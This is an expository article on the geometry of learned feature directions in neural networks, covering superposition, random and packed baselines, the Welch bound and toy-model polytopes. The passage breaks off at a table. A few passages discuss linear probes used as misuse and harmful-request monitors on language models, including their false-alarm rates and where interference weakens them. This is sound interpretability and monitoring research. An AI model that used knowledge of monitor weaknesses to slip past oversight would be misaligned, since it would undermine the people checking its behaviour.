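# Are Learned Feature Directions Random, Optimally Packed or Structured?

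## What feature directions are, and three ways they could be arranged

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one per layer, and computes its output from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, have found that many recognisable properties of an input correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A language model may have one direction for French text, another for computer code and another for requests that sound harmful. There seem to be more of these directions than the space has dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another. They might be arranged as if drawn at random, spread as far apart as possible, or grouped by what they represent.

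### Points, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

If a layer outputs d numbers for each input, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. In large language models, d is often in the thousands. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and held only loosely to the one they preferred.

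The linear representation hypothesis connects features to the space. It holds that each feature has a fixed direction, that the activation moves along that direction when the feature is present, and that the movements for different features simply add up:

$$h \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_F w_F$$

Here h is the activation and F is the number of features. Each w is a feature direction, a vector of length 1. Each x is the strength of that feature in the current input, and it is zero when the feature is absent. A feature is active when its strength is nonzero.

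The idea is older than today's language models. Researchers who trained vectors for single words noticed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as it would if one direction carried gender. How general such regularities are depends on what one tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also describes a model trained on moves of the board game Othello. A linear readout was right 62–75% of the time about whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% of the time about whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than by color.

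Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, which seems reasonable. Any study of the angles between feature directions covers only the features that a direction describes well.

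### Overlap, superposition and interference

The overlap between two feature directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which for vectors of length 1 equals their inner product. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a d-dimensional space, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other. If a model represents more than d features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

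Overlap has a cost. The natural way to read feature i is to take the inner product of the activation with its direction, which gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the wanted signal. The sum is interference from every other active feature, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with feature i.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colour. Three features lie in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The three arrows are 120 degrees apart, and each pair overlaps by −1/2. Pure red at full strength gives readings of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the other two. A network can correct this exactly with a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Red and green together at full strength give 1/2 for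 red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so the pair is still recognisable, but each colour reads at half its true strength.

The scheme fails when three colours are active. Equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel to the zero point, which also represents black. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no method of reading can tell them apart. Each mixture of at most two colours has its own point, but a simple readout can still miss one of the colours. For red at 1 and green at 0.4, the green reading is −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero.

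So the scheme works if few features are active at once, a property researchers call sparsity. Most texts are not about marine biology, and very few are about both marine biology and abstract algebra. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features must share one dimension. Suppose each occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. The model could store one and ignore the other, giving an expected squared error of 0.01. Or it could point them in opposite directions, so that a positive number signals the first and a negative number the second. The model then misreads the features only when both occur, once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error drops to 0.0002.

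That saving requires a nonlinear step such as the ReLU. The best purely linear readout of the same number of features recovers only half the variance of each, no matter how rare they are. Linear readout is still limited for larger sets of features, but less severely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a layer can make a very large number of features linearly readable, because the number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The number of dimensions also grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, so it rises much faster with simultaneous activity than with the total number of features.

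### Where the directions come from

Some directions can be read directly from a language model's weights, without estimation. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its embedding matrix. It ends by comparing its last activation with one vector per token in an output matrix, to score each candidate for the next token. Both matrices have far more vectors than dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point to more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and they found strong superposition in four families of open language models. However, these vectors belong to tokens, so a direction for a concept such as gender has to come from differences between them. The matrices also provide little information about the layers in between.

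A linear probe detects a property that somebody has named in advance. The researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations, and fits a weight vector whose inner product with the activation is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probe detects the property when this score passes a chosen threshold. For long texts, researchers usually average the score over tokens. Probes need almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to misuse probes, some more complex than linear ones, in the public versions of Google's model.

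The angles between probes can differ from the angles between the features they detect, because a good probe's weights need not point along its feature's direction. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" and a "happy" direction that overlap. A perfect cat probe is perpendicular to the happy direction, so that happiness doesn't change its score, and it therefore can't point exactly along the cat direction. Garg and colleagues also construct cases in which many feature directions are highly correlated but every feature is still linearly readable.

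Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without requiring researchers to name properties first. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation, computes a strength for each direction in a long list called the dictionary, sets most of those strengths to zero, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the rest. Training adjusts the dictionary until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at which inputs activate it. This produces a large set of candidate directions, typically several times d or more, and most studies of feature geometry in trained models use such a set. But the researcher chooses the dictionary's length, and an SAE will return a full dictionary whether or not the model has that many features. Shi and colleagues cite another reason not to take the entries at face value: SAEs whose directions barely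 moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Three predictions

If feature directions are arranged like random vectors in d dimensions, their overlaps centre on zero with a spread of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. A few pairs will by chance overlap by several times that. Knowing what two features mean would not help predict their overlap. We would expect this arrangement if high-dimensional space has so much room that training never needs to organise the directions.

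If the directions are optimally packed, training has penalized every overlap and pushed the directions apart. The sign of this is that no two directions overlap much, whereas some pairs in a random set would. A low average overlap doesn't distinguish optimally packed sets from random ones, because random sets have one too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured the average squared interference of random sets under the best linear readout and found it within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum.

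If the directions are structured, some overlaps are larger than chance would produce, and a rule determines which ones. The rule might depend on meaning, so that similar concepts have similar directions. Or it might depend on which concepts occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, and found that words that appear together came to share directions. When "December" is active, it adds to the reading for "Christmas", and since the two words tend to occur together, this interference is often correct. The rule might also depend on what the model has to compute. For example, a model that has to count forward through the days of the week may benefit from having their directions arranged in order.

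These answers can all be true of one model, at different scales. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, heads and tails point opposite ways along a separate axis, and the two groups do not interfere, so the geometry is meaningful only within each group. In a real dictionary, pairs of unrelated features far outnumber pairs of related ones. A list of 16,000 directions contains about 128 million pairs. If every direction had ten meaningful neighbours, only about 80,000 pairs would be meaningful, under a tenth of one percent, and a histogram of all overlaps could look random. Prieto and colleagues argue that packing and structure can also operate together, with correlated features arranged to reinforce one another and a ReLU removing the harmful interference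 that remains.

A single pair of directions with an overlap near −1, called an antipodal pair, is no easier to interpret. The model may have packed two unrelated features onto one line, as in the one-dimensional example above. The features may be real opposites, such as heads and tails. Or the SAE may have produced the pair. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so according to *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a two-sided alternative, they must use two opposite entries to represent both ends of an axis such as male–female, or lose one end. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) documents many such pairs among entries that are active on a large share of inputs, and interprets each pair as two entries representing one line. Opposite directions also don't guarantee opposite meanings. A blinded audit in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rarely found nameable opposites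 on the two sides of a two-sided entry, even though pushing the entry in each direction had opposing effects on the model.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a probe detects only one concept, or an edit changes only one, depends on the angles between feature directions. If the directions are random, leakage from any one unrelated feature is small and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. If they are optimally packed, that leakage also has an upper limit. If they are structured, leakage comes mostly from the concepts closest to the target. Those concepts may also be the most likely to be active alongside it, in which case errors are concentrated where a monitor most needs to tell concepts apart.

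Some failures in practice look like this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the harmful-request probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Overlapping directions could cause this, but so could training examples in which harmful content and harmful-sounding words always appeared together, and we can't tell which from the false-alarm rate alone.

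Interventions give a more direct measurement. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward about fifty behaviours each and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Steering adds a direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median shift of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. Yet similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. This is partly because cosine similarity is symmetric, while the side effects often were not. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A small overlap between two directions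 is therefore weak evidence that changing one behaviour will not affect the other.

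## Set the baselines: random directions and the best possible packing

To judge whether feature directions look random or optimally packed, we need to know how much random directions overlap and how little overlap is possible. Both depend only on the number of directions, F, and the number of dimensions, d, so we can work them out before looking at a model.

### How much random directions overlap

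We draw two unit vectors independently, each equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate the first vector onto the first coordinate axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so the mean overlap is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the overlap is therefore exactly 1/√d.

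Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution. The probability density of an overlap ρ is proportional to

$$(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

and approaches a normal curve as d grows. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, and about 95% of pairs have an overlap between −0.071 and 0.071.

The largest overlap in a set also depends on how many pairs there are. F directions form F(F−1)/2 pairs, and with more pairs the most extreme one lies further out. When d is large and F is not astronomically larger, the results of Cai and colleagues put the largest overlap near

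$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln F-\ln\ln F}{d}}$$

The largest overlap among random directions grows very slowly with F. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 directions in 768 dimensions raises it by about 3%. It falls faster as d increases, and in a small space chance alone produces large overlaps. For example, the largest overlap among 50 random directions in 30 dimensions is around 0.6.

Cai and colleagues suggest using the largest overlap to test whether vectors are spread evenly over all directions. Their test rejects that hypothesis when the largest overlap is too big. In five-dimensional simulations, it rejected over 99% of samples whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, but only 18% when the correlation was 0.5, so passing it is weak evidence of randomness. The test also can't detect packed directions, because their largest overlap is smaller than chance would produce, while that of clustered directions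 is larger. A test for feature geometry has to cover both cases.

### Room for exponentially many directions

Writers on superposition often say that a d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, usually citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Under the lemma, any N points can be mapped into roughly (log N)/ε² dimensions with their distances almost unchanged, where ε sets the permitted distortion. Applying it to the N perpendicular coordinate axes of an N-dimensional space gives N nearly perpendicular directions in far fewer dimensions.

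Random directions lead to the same conclusion by a shorter route. The probability that two of them overlap by more than ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Multiplying by the number of pairs shows that a random set contains, on average, fewer than F²e^(−dε²/2) pairs that break the limit. If that number is below 1, some draws must contain no such pair at all. A set with every overlap below ε therefore exists whenever

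$$F < e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

The exponent contains the square of ε, so the guaranteed number of directions depends heavily on how much overlap one tolerates. In 768 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 32 million directions with a limit of 0.3, but only six with a limit of 0.1, even though 768 perpendicular directions exist. In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 guarantees about 28,000. The guaranteed number does grow exponentially with dimension, but at the sizes of real models it can be anywhere from a handful to tens of millions or more.

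The argument also shows only that room exists, not that training uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that geometric bounds in general limit which arrangements are possible without predicting which one training produces. If anything, the argument makes near-perpendicular directions less informative, since a network that never organised its directions would have them too.

It is also unclear whether the features can be read from an activation, which is a sum of several directions. Shi and colleagues note that keeping pairs of directions apart does not guarantee that one can recover the terms of the sum. For example, the three colour arrows at 120 degrees are as far apart as three arrows in a plane can be, but equal amounts of all three cancel to zero.

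### The Welch bound and the frames that meet it

The Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be, even when the directions are chosen to minimize it. Its proof is short enough to follow in full.

Put all the overlaps into an F-by-F table, the Gram matrix, with 1s on the diagonal because each direction overlaps perfectly with itself. Since the directions lie in d dimensions, this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes). Two standard facts connect the eigenvalues to the table. They add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is F, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. For d numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the numbers are equal. Here that means each eigenvalue is F/d, so the squared entries add up to at least F²/d. Removing the F ones on the diagonal and dividing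 by the F(F−1) remaining entries gives

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{F-d}{d\,(F-1)}$$

The coherence is the largest absolute overlap in the set. It cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square overlap, so it is at least the square root of the right-hand side.

A set reaches the floor for the average when all d eigenvalues are equal, which means that the directions cover the space evenly. Such a set is called a tight frame. A tight frame also reaches the bound for the largest overlap exactly when all its overlaps have the same size, and it is then called an equiangular tight frame. The three colour arrows are a small example. A larger one has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. Strohmer and Heath collect these results from coding theory and geometry in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*.

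For F random directions in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 1/d, and the lowest possible value is (F−d)/(F−1) times that. With twice as many directions as dimensions, this factor is about one half, so we can use the average to tell a tight frame from a random set. With forty times as many, the factor is above 0.97 and the difference almost vanishes.

An equiangular tight frame in d dimensions can have at most d(d+1)/2 directions. Each direction w gives a symmetric d-by-d matrix wwᵀ, and these matrices are linearly independent when all the overlaps have the same size, below 1. The space of symmetric d-by-d matrices has d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so there cannot be more directions than that. In three dimensions the limit is six.

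Most sizes below the limit have no such frame either. For five directions in three dimensions, an example from Strohmer and Heath, the Welch bound is 0.408, but the best arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.447. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use an older theorem that rules out many more cases. Unless F is d+1 or 2d, an equiangular tight frame in real space can exist only if 1 divided by the coherence is an odd integer.

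For every F and d, some set of F unit vectors in d dimensions has the lowest attainable coherence, whether or not it meets the Welch bound. Strohmer and Heath call such a set a Grassmannian frame. Finding one means arranging F lines through the origin so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. No general formula is known, so people search numerically. *Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection* (Dhillon, Heath and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that alternates between two steps on the Gram matrix. The first step reduces overlaps that exceed a target. This usually leaves a matrix that no set of d-dimensional vectors could produce, so the second step adjusts the eigenvalues to fix that, which undoes some of the reduction. Repeating the two steps often leads to a matrix that satisfies both conditions. The resulting packings are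 about as good as the best known, but this kind of search seldom proves that no better packing exists.

### An example with 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The autoencoder's dictionary has 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, and the paper computes both baselines at that size.

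A random set of this size has a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√768, or 0.0361. That is only about 1% above the Welch bound of 0.0356, the lowest value that any arrangement could have.

The largest overlaps are much further apart. Among about 512 million random pairs, the largest overlap should be about six standard deviations from the mean, using a normal approximation. One standard deviation is 0.036, so the largest overlap should be about 0.22. A more exact formula from Cai and colleagues gives the same figure. Based on the exact density, about nine in ten random sets should have a largest overlap between 0.21 and 0.23.

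For the packed baseline, Fel and colleagues adapted a recent solver to run on a graphics processor, because ordinary gradient descent converged too slowly. After six hours, the solver reached a coherence of 0.066. The true optimum lies between 0.066 and the Welch bound, but cannot equal the bound. Equality requires at most 295,296 directions, which 32,000 satisfies, but it also requires 1 divided by the bound to be an odd integer, and here it is 28.05.

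| | Random set | Best packing found | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.0361 | at least 0.0356 | 0.0356 |
| Largest overlap | about 0.22 | 0.066 | 0.0356 |
| Pairs overlapping by more than 0.066 | about 35 million | none | none |

Packing can redistribute the total squared overlap but barely lower it, because the random set is already close to the minimum. The solver removed every large overlap, so other pairs must overlap more than they would by chance. In a perfect equiangular frame, every overlap would be 0.0356 or −0.0356. A histogram of them would show two spikes and nothing near zero, where the histogram for a random set peaks.

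The tail of the histogram is therefore a better basis than its average for comparing a dictionary with these baselines. A single duplicated direction pushes the largest overlap to 1, so the number of pairs with overlap above 0.066 is a more robust measure. About 7% of random pairs exceed that value, so a dictionary would have to be very well packed to have almost none.

### Why a low average says so little

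As with the cat probe, the best readout of a feature may not point along the feature's own direction. A fairer average would give every feature its best linear readout, but Borobia and colleagues prove that this average measures something other than whether a set is random or packed.

Choose a readout vector g for feature i and scale it so that g·wᵢ = 1, which means the feature reads at its true strength. The cross-talk is the sum of (g·wⱼ)² over all the other features. To minimise it, form the d-by-d matrix S by adding up wⱼwⱼᵀ over all F directions. The sum of (g·wⱼ)² over every feature, including i, is gᵀSg. The contribution of feature i is fixed at 1, so the cross-talk is gᵀSg − 1. Minimising this subject to g·wᵢ = 1 is a standard problem with the solution

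$$g = \frac{S^{-1}w_i}{h_i}, \qquad h_i = w_i^{\top}S^{-1}w_i, \qquad \text{smallest cross-talk} = \frac{1}{h_i}-1$$

The number hᵢ is the leverage of feature i. It is 1 when the other features leave a dimension free for it, and close to 0 when many directions lie in the same part of the space.

The leverages always add up to d, because their sum is the trace of S⁻¹S, the d-by-d identity matrix. Their average is therefore c = d/F for every set of this size. Expanding the square on the right-hand side below, and using that total, confirms the identity:

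$$\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - \frac{F^2}{d} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{(h_i-c)^2}{c^2\,h_i}$$

The left-hand side is the amount by which total cross-talk exceeds its minimum. This excess depends only on how unevenly leverage is spread, which the right-hand side measures with extra weight on features that have little leverage. The right-hand side is zero only when every feature has leverage d/F, and the average cross-talk is then (F−d)/(d(F−1)), the same floor as before.

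For example, when three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, each has leverage 2/3 and the average cross-talk is 1/4, which is the floor. If two of them instead point along the horizontal axis and the third along the vertical, the leverages become 1/2, 1/2 and 1. They still add up to 2, but they are uneven, and the average cross-talk rises to 1/3.

Random directions in a large space have nearly equal leverages because no region is much more crowded than another. So the random sets that Borobia and colleagues measured were almost at the floor, at every size from 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension. A result close to the floor is therefore not evidence that training arranged the directions. It has to be compared with a matched control, here a random set with the same F and d. Every trained-model dictionary that Borobia and colleagues examined was further from the floor than its control.

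Borobia and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that reaching the floor is not a sign of quality. If a set of d perpendicular directions is listed k times, then F = kd, the matrix S is k times the identity, and every leverage is 1/k. The set lies exactly on the floor, so its average squared overlap is as low as possible. But its coherence is 1, the worst possible value, because it contains identical directions, and no readout can distinguish between the k identical features. With 42 copies in 768 dimensions, this useless arrangement would have about the same average overlap as the random set and the solver's packing.

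### What packing gains over chance

Lower coherence matters if it lets a model use more features at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off, and ask how many can be on before a readout fails. Their readout takes the inner product of the activation with each feature direction, subtracts a threshold chosen for that feature, and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if the output is positive for exactly the features that are on.

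Suppose first that features switch on independently and with equal probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log F active features, if the directions form a tight frame with fairly low coherence. The reason is that interference from independent features partly cancels. Each of k active features contributes an overlap of typical size 1/√d, with either sign, so the total has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The readout works while this total stays below one half for all F features at once. The most extreme of F normal variables lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations out, which gives

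$$k \approx \frac{d}{8\ln F}$$

For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, that is about nine active features. This is an estimate, not a guarantee. The theorem's condition includes a penalty for coherence, and at this size even the solver's packing does not meet that condition with useful confidence. But the estimate depends only on the average squared overlap, which is nearly the same for random and packed directions, so we should expect packing to gain very little here.

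In the worst case, the readout must succeed for every possible set of k active features, including sets whose overlaps with some other feature all have the same sign. Interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k, so the limits on k are much lower. For directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee recovery for k up to order √(d/log F). For an equiangular tight frame with more than d+1 directions, they find the exact limit, which is about √d/2 when F is much larger than d. This agrees with the finding by Garg and colleagues that the number of dimensions linear readout needs grows roughly with the square of k.

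The difference of √(log F) arises because any one direction in a random set has a few neighbours with unusually large overlaps, and the worst case activates exactly those. The theorems do not prove that Gaussian directions do worse, because the upper limit for them is also of order √d, but the size of the largest random overlaps suggests that they do.

In the example, we can use coherence to calculate how many active features are guaranteed to be recoverable. If no overlap exceeds μ, then m active features produce at most mμ of interference. By the criterion that Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive, the random set's coherence of 0.22 guarantees recovery of any two active features, and the solver's 0.066 guarantees any eight. An equiangular frame on the Welch bound would guarantee fourteen, if one existed at this size. The random set probably allows recovery of somewhat more than two, because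 the calculation treats every overlap as if it were the largest.

Optimal packing thus reduces the worst-case overlap between directions by a factor of perhaps three or four, but barely changes the typical overlap. If features occurred independently and training minimised average error, an optimal arrangement would have little advantage over a random one. Packing helps more when the same overlapping features keep occurring together, or when someone deliberately searches for inputs that combine them.

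## Recognise optimal packing: polytopes in toy models

Nobody has the true list of features in a large language model, so it is hard to say how well the model packs them. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and can read their directions from the weights. Elhage and colleagues published the best-known toy model of superposition in September 2022, and it learns regular packings. These packings do not have the smallest possible absolute overlaps, because positive and negative overlaps have different effects in this model.

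### A network that only stores features

The input is a list x of F feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get an activation with only d numbers, then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column Wᵢ is the vector that feature i adds to the activation at full strength. It can have any length, including zero if the model ignores the feature. To read feature i, the network takes the inner product of h with the same vector, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the average squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

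$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, a model with d dimensions does best by storing the d most important features at right angles and dropping the rest, however sparse the features are. In one experiment with the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. On dense inputs, the network kept only the five most important features. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by arranging the less important ones in antipodal pairs.

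### Why negative overlap costs so little

Suppose only feature j is active, with strength x, so the correct reading for any other feature i is 0. With no bias, the reading before the ReLU is x(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). If this is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero and there is no error, but if it is positive, it passes through and adds its square to the loss. A linear readout would add the square to the loss in both cases.

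Negative overlap increases the loss when both features are active, but sparse features are rarely active together, as with the two features that shared one dimension. Most of the loss therefore comes from inputs with a single active feature.

A model with d dimensions can store at most 2d features without any positive overlap (inner product). We can prove this by picking one feature vector of length 1 and subtracting from every other vector its component along that one. This lowers the overlap between any two of the others by the product of their overlaps with the first. Neither of those overlaps is positive, so their product is not negative, and the remaining vectors still have no positive overlaps. At most one of them becomes zero, the one pointing exactly opposite to the first. Each such step therefore removes one dimension and at most two vectors, which gives the limit of 2d. Placing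 d antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes reaches this limit.

To store more than that, the network needs a negative bias, which pushes small positive readings below zero so that the ReLU removes them. The bias also lowers a feature's own reading, and the network compensates with longer vectors. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss in the limit where one feature is active at a time. For five features in a plane, it finds a regular pentagon with vectors of length 1.170 and a bias of −0.282.

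In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. The ReLU sets the negative readings of the distant pair to zero. With vectors of length 1 and no bias, each neighbour's reading would be 31% of the active feature's strength. With the optimal length and bias, each neighbour's reading is zero until the active feature exceeds two thirds of full strength, and only 0.14 at full strength. But these values make the active feature's own reading less accurate. It is 1.09 at full strength and zero for any strength below 0.21.

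### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of the space each feature has to itself, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes feature i itself. For vectors of length 1, D is 1 divided by the sum of squared overlaps, so a feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair, the squared overlaps are 1 and 1, so D = 1/2. In a triangle, they are 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so D = 2/3. In a pentagon, they are 1, 0.095 twice and 0.655 twice, which add up to 2.5, so D = 2/5.

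| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is roughly a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. In every row, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, as in any tight frame of equally long vectors. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) called the same quantity capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and proved that its total over all features cannot exceed d.

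D squares the overlaps, so two features with the same direction have D = 1/2, just as two with opposite directions do. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found such a case when he solved the model for two features in one dimension, in a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues. When both features were important and not very sparse, the best solution gave them nearly equal positive weights, so the model's output did not separate them. A value of 1/2 therefore indicates an antipodal pair only if the overlap is also close to −1.

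### 400 features in 30 dimensions

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. A stored feature has a vector of length close to 1, so the sum of the squared entries of W is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became sparser, this average levelled off at 1, and again at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. The values of D for individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with another cluster at 0 for features the model had not learned.

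These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how equal electric charges should sit on a sphere to minimise their total energy. Four charges on an ordinary sphere form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube. In the toy model, suppose the number of stored features is fixed, each has a vector of length 1 and the biases are zero. When one feature is active at a time, the only part of the loss that depends on the arrangement of the vectors is the sum of their squared positive overlaps. This sum is like an energy for points on a sphere that repel each other only when they are less than 90 degrees apart.

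The sphere in this experiment has 30 dimensions, yet the shapes occupy only one, two or three, apparently because large solutions split into small ones in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangle around the equator with one charge at each pole. Elhage and colleagues saw features at D = 2/3 and 1/2, as expected if the triangle and the poles are separate groups that do not interfere. They saw no cluster at 3/5, the value for five features sharing three dimensions equally. They suggest that the split helps the model because each feature can then interfere with only a few others.

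A standard theorem partly explains these shapes. If no two vectors have a positive dot product, they divide into perpendicular groups, each with either as many vectors as dimensions or one more. Antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra are the regular groups with one extra vector. The pentagon and the square antiprism exceed the two features per dimension that this allows, so some of their features must have positive dot products.

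This kind of packing is optimal for the toy model's loss but not as a Grassmannian frame. The triangle with two poles has a coherence of 1, because the poles are antipodal, whereas the best arrangement of five directions in three dimensions has a coherence of 0.447. A test based on absolute overlaps would therefore score this packing very poorly, even though it suits a ReLU readout very well. Anyone looking for such packings in a trained model has to keep the signs of the overlaps.

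### How the shapes bend and jump

The shapes are regular because all the features are alike. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, which formed a regular pentagon. They then changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon was replaced by two antipodal pairs, and the model no longer represented the rare feature. The change was abrupt because the two arrangements have separate loss curves, which cross at that frequency.

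Training does not always find the best arrangement, even in a model this small. Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues studied six features in a plane, where a regular hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a pentagon that ignores the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069. In their runs, the loss stayed flat while the vectors formed a square or a pentagon, and dropped suddenly when the shape changed. They never saw a pentagon turn into the better hexagon, so training can get stuck in a regular arrangement that is not optimal.

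### Why full capacity separates features into groups

Ivanov and colleagues proved a general result about models that use all their capacity, meaning that the values of D add up to d. As before, let S be the sum of WⱼWⱼᵀ over all features, and let hᵢ = WᵢᵀS⁻¹Wᵢ be the leverage of feature i. The denominator of Dᵢ equals WᵢᵀSWᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert W_i\rVert^4 \;\leq\; (W_i^{\top} S\, W_i)\,(W_i^{\top} S^{-1} W_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_i \leq h_i$$

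The leverages add up to d, so the values of D can add up to d only if Dᵢ = hᵢ for every stored feature. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires SWᵢ to be a multiple of Wᵢ, so each feature vector lies in one eigenspace of S, a set of directions that S stretches by the same factor. Ivanov and colleagues call this spectral localisation. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. Within each eigenspace, the feature vectors form a tight frame.

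The rock-paper-scissors and heads-or-tails example has the same arrangement as the five charges above. The columns below are rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails:

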